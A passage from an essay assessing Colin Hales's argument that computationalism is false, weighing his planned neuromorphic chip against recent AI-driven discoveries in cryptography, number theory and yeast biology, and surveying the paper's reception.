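The hardware Hales has described building is much more modest. In August 2022, in a message headed *Fwd: Neuromorphic Chips*, he said he was making a single patch of membrane, enlarged more than 50,000 times, with "one big ugly 'ion channel'" in the middle. At that scale, a channel 10 nanometres wide becomes half a millimetre wide. He was still calibrating the equipment that positions the sensor, but predicted the "endless argument" would be over before the end of the year. In June he had told the AGI list that the chip he was building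 would be AGI "because it can't be anything else".

In December 2024 Hales was still writing that no inorganic replicant of the brain existed. In October 2025 he posted a computed picture of a neuron's field. Even a successful membrane patch would show only that an artificial object can produce one small piece of the field, not that the piece thinks.

Other engineers have connected artificial neurons to living ones. Northwestern Engineering's *Printed neurons communicate with living brain cells* (2026) describes flexible printed devices whose electrical signals triggered responses in real neurons in slices of mouse brain. The devices are a small step towards the kind of replacement part that Chalmers imagines, but they don't test Hales's theory, because the team did not set out to copy the brain's whole field.

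### Comparing the chip with a computer

Hales wants the chip partly as a scientific control. In a December 2020 message to the AGI list, Hales complained that AI researchers had spent 65 years assuming that algorithms on general-purpose computers can achieve cognition. A proper test must allow for the possibility that this assumption is false. Researchers would therefore compare the computer, which discards the brain's physics, with the chip, which keeps it.

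In the same message he quoted his preprint, where he says that a computer might match natural brain function in circumstances nobody yet understands, and that this possibility "is not contested". In 2011 he had called computationalism "false, with certainty". The later position is more reasonable, and it justifies the experiment, which would have little point if the result were already known.

The list member who had brought up *Moby-Dick* questioned what Hales would learn if the chip failed. If the chip turned out to be intelligent and a computer running the same algorithm did not, Hales might have evidence that the chip's physics was necessary. He comes closest to answering the question about failure in his 2012 article, where he expects his artificial tissue to "stumble and fall" like the Wright brothers' early flights, and expects to learn about cognition from those failures.

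This is a fair answer about engineering, since a builder can learn from a chip that doesn't work, but a poor one about computationalism. The chip might fail because it was too small or because Hales had wired it badly, and we couldn't learn from either fault whether a computer can think. Even if the chip learned a task and the computer didn't, the computer's program might be bad. If both learned it, the field would be unnecessary for that task.

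A less ambitious experiment could be more useful. Hales could build a handful of artificial neurons, compute their fields, predict when each will fire, and compare the predictions with measurements. Accurate predictions would suggest that a computer can reproduce whatever the field contributes to behaviour. If the predictions kept failing after he ruled out ordinary mistakes, he would have evidence for the first of Resch's options, that nobody can accurately simulate the brain's physics.

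Neither experiment would show whether the chip felt anything, because the chip and the computer could behave identically whether one, both or neither of them had experiences. Hales would still need a reason to think the field produces experience, and copying the field into a chip doesn't provide one.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, but for a different reason. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He treats whether AI can be intelligent as a separate question. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

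When Seth lectured in Melbourne in October 2023, Hales complained online that computational approaches were expected to make the problem of consciousness "dissolve". The two are closer than that suggests on whether computation is enough. But Hales thinks inorganic material could carry the essential ingredient, and his chip would not be alive. Seth might consider the chip a better candidate for consciousness than an ordinary computer, because it is more like a brain. If consciousness requires life, though, Hales would be leaving out the essential ingredient, as he accuses programmers of doing.

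## What the paper implies for AI, and how it has fared

The abstract of *On the status of computationalism as a law of nature* ends with two claims about AI. The first is that AGI will not succeed on computationalist principles, and the second is that computed models of human cognition will never create a mind. The claims need to be assessed separately because different evidence bears on each.

The claim about AGI predicts what machines will be able to do, so anyone can test it by giving computers harder and harder work and checking the results. If "mind" means something that has experiences, as it usually does in Hales's writing, the claim about minds is harder to test, because no list of achievements could settle it. We would need a theory of consciousness good enough to determine which physical systems have experiences, and nobody has one that most researchers accept.

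When Hales complained to the Everything List in 2009 that AGI researchers were wasting millions on a false belief, Meeker replied that the money would be well spent if they could create something that "acts as if" it had a mind. Hales's complaint was about money, and a company that wants a program to design drugs has little reason to care whether the program feels anything. That question matters a great deal, however, to someone deciding whether it is wrong to switch the program off.

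Hales could treat the two claims as one because he thought that original science requires experience. On that view, a computer without a mind can't do science, so it can't have general intelligence either. In 2022 a sympathetic member of the AGI list, halfway through the paper by Hales and Ericson, made a similar connection, attributing machines' lack of common sense to their lack of consciousness.

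### How sure was Hales?

In 2011 Colin Hales was certain that computationalism is false as a general law, but claimed only to have support for his two conclusions about AI. By December 2020 he sounded less certain and more concerned that an experiment was missing. He told the AGI list that a general-purpose computer might yet match a brain, though he thought that assuming so had "failed non-stop for 65 years". In December 2024 he wrote "Not proved!" on the social network Bluesky. In July 2025 he wrote there of a "formal disproof", which he took to predict that AGI is unlikely on general-purpose computers.

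Hales went from a refutation to an open question and then back to a disproof, so he has not steadily retreated. He could partly reconcile these positions by saying that the disproof applies to the general law, while the prospects for AGI depend on evidence. One exception refutes a law, but a computer that fails at one unusual task might still do nearly everything a person can. That would explain why he wrote "lends support" in 2011 and "unlikely" in 2025.

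It doesn't explain why he left the question open in 2020, because if scenario B is sound, no program can match a human scientist in every respect.

In the same 2020 message Hales asked critics for "counter-evidence, not opinions". There is now a good deal of it, at least on AGI.

### Discoveries made by computers

Under Hales's criterion, from scenario C, computationalism would gain support if a computer passed a test of scientific behaviour that required original work on something unknown. His imagined robot was a formal model of a human scientist, whereas today's AI systems learn mostly from large amounts of text and further training on tasks. His argument still applies to them. He expected the robot to fail because it was a formal system, and he counted every program as one.

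One recent discovery concerns a puzzle in cryptography. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign digital messages. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a "seed" for each curve, a string of 20 bytes that fixes part of its equation, without explaining where the seeds came from. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best lead anyone had. Jerry Solinas of the NSA had reportedly made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and later forgotten the sentence. People searched for it, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty.

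In October 2026 an employee of Anthropic, an AI company, gave the problem to an internal version of its model Claude. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee did not mention the joke sentence. Claude solved the problem in under half an hour and found that no sentence had been used. Somebody at the NSA had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and tried its output 20 bytes at a time until it gave a valid curve. The seed for one popular curve, P-256, came from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

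Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing his own version of the procedure to check the answer. A seed has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values, so nobody would find the published ones by luck. The procedure yields roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for which ones the NSA left out.

This is awkward for Hales. Claude's builders could not have scripted the answer, because they didn't know it. Claude could also find out when it was wrong, since a mistaken guess about the generator would have produced the wrong bytes. Hales's argument in scenario B requires that a program be unable to discover its own errors in this way. At least one person must once have known the answer, since it is a fact about what some people did in 1997, and Hales could object on that ground. But he accepts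 independent rediscovery as real science, and in his two-room test the experimenters know the pattern all along.

Hales might still want an example from nature. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have connected language models and automated reasoning to a robotic laboratory that studies brewer's yeast. Wik (2026) writes in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that people gave the system data on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with the results of earlier studies. The system then chose promising questions, recommended experiments, judged the outcomes and revised its hypotheses. The researchers report new biological discoveries with minimal human intervention, though they describe the work the system takes over as the routine cycles of forming and testing hypotheses.

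Ross King, the senior researcher on the yeast study, built a predecessor of the Chalmers system, a robot scientist called Adam, before Hales's paper appeared. According to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Adam was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by forming hypotheses and testing them in physical experiments. It represented rival hypotheses about yeast genes in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. King's team published this work in 2009, the same year Hales told the Everything List that a formal system can never know when it is wrong. Adam had no language model and no general intelligence, but it was a formal system that lowered the probability it assigned to a hypothesis when the yeast didn't behave as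 predicted.

The most difficult of the recent discoveries is in number theory. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If you allow multiples of √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Mathematicians measure the failure with a finite structure called the class group. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that, across all the systems built on the square root of a negative number, the class group has on average exactly two members that give the neutral element when you combine five copies of them.

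Mathematicians had settled the corresponding question for three in 1971. For five, they couldn't even show that the average stays below some fixed number, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese report on the result. In December 2026, Google DeepMind released a 191-page proof that the average is exactly two. DeepMind checked the main theorems with Lean, a program that tests every logical step. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026), a team of AI agents called Cogentic, running on an unreleased version of Gemini 4, generated the arguments, and Carlo Pagano, a number theorist who had been Lenstra's doctoral student, steered the agents.

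The claim about AGI could still be true, since Hales set no deadline and a system can be brilliant at number theory and still be bad at something most adults find easy. But he supported the claim by arguing that computers can't do original science on the unknown. They now do some, so anyone who still expects AGI to fail on computers needs a different reason.

For most people, these results don't affect the claim about minds, because Valsorda's check comes out the same whether Claude was curious about the seeds or felt nothing. Hales can't separate the two as easily, because he holds that real science requires experience. If he accepts that Claude or the yeast system did real science, he must also accept that a computer had experiences, and he loses the claim about minds along with the claim about AGI. He could keep the claim about minds by dropping the premise that science requires experience,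 but then he would have no reason to expect a machine without experience to be a bad scientist. So he would probably want to deny that this was real science.

### What Hales could answer

Hales could first object that Claude and Gemini learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so their discoveries may borrow from people who did observe the world consciously. That is partly true, but human scientists also learn from other people's writing, and Hales himself complained that they learn their craft by imitating mentors. Training would explain away the seed result only if that writing had contained the answer, and the account in circulation was wrong.

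A better version of this reply is that people supplied all the ideas Claude needed, such as random number generators and computer clocks, and Claude only had to combine them correctly. King considers it an unsolved problem how a machine could "invent concepts that were not explicitly specified by its designers". This is close to Hales's complaint in scenario A that a machine can describe new things only with the models it already has. I think that complaint is the part of his case that has aged best.

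Still, the problem may be solvable even though no one has solved it yet, and most human scientists never invent a concept of that kind either. A fairer test might be to train a model only on pre-1900 writing, give it later measurements, and see whether it arrives at anything like relativity.

Hales could also point to human direction. Pagano steered Cogentic, and King says that people are still essential for deciding what to study. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the Virtual Lab, where AI agents designed small antibody fragments that worked in laboratory tests, but a person set the agenda, fixed the software tools and ran the tests. The amount of direction varies a lot, however. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Cogentic produced six mathematical papers for which people only wrote the initial prompt. One contains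 a method for factoring whole numbers that improves on the best proven result since 1992.

A person still had to write the prompt, but supervisors routinely give problems to doctoral students, and we don't conclude that the students can't do science. If Hales requires more independence than that, he has to say how much, and then check that human scientists have it.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology, and the announcement drew a related complaint. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports the view that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools, a view at odds with presenting an AI as the discoverer. This point about credit is reasonable, but it doesn't help Hales much because it applies to human discoverers too.

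Hales's best reply to the number theory is that a proof isn't an experiment. He never denied that formal systems can derive theorems, so he could accept every proof Cogentic has produced without changing his argument. The yeast experiments matter more to that argument than the class group proofs, even though the mathematics is more impressive.

The evidence from laboratories is also thinner. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, writes that laboratory work has confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but that the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". She explains this without appealing to consciousness. A computer can check a candidate proof at almost no cost, whereas biological tests are slow and expensive and may answer only part of the question, for human biologists as well as for AI.

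These results also don't test what Hales said about liars. King thinks science suits AI partly because "nature is honest", meaning that yeast does not try to fool the experimenter. A computer that does well in King's laboratory might do badly among people who are trying to mislead it. Hales's two-room test, with the misleading laws he briefly suggested adding, would be more informative on this question than another theorem.

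### Reception

PhilArchive, an online index of philosophy papers, lists no citations of Hales's paper. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the index is incomplete and the journal's readers included engineers and computer scientists as well as philosophers. PhilArchive also records 42 downloads since 2012, but it hosts no copy of the paper, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people read it.

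The public discussion took place mostly on mailing lists, and much of it was not about the published paper. Marchal, Meeker and Anciaux responded in 2009 to Hales's description of a manuscript. Resch's 2011 challenge was about simulating brains, and the 2020 arguments on the AGI list were about the chip.

In one of those 2020 exchanges, a member called WriterOfMinds, who disagreed with Hales but was tired of watching people talk past him, compared him to the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese perfectly, without understanding his answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Hales thanked WriterOfMinds for "opening this door" and said his chip preprint might be read as completing Searle's argument, though Searle had not inspired it.

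The comparison with Searle's Chinese room fits only part of Hales's view. Searle assumes that the rulebook works perfectly and denies that following it produces any understanding. That would support Hales's claim about minds, but it gives no reason to expect computers to fail at science or any other task.

Hales was sometimes hard to follow. In August 2022 Stuart LaForge, a member of another list, asked whether he meant existing neuromorphic chips, and whether he would believe that one was conscious. Hales answered that he did not mean those chips, and added that LaForge probably wouldn't "be able to fully appreciate the difference".

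More recent interest in Hales has centred on his theory of the brain's electromagnetic field, which the podcast Diamond Mind advertised as the subject of its hour-long interview with him in 2025. Other researchers have meanwhile come to doubt that computers could be conscious, but this doesn't show that his paper persuaded them. Seth's doubts, for example, come from biology and don't depend on an artificial scientist.
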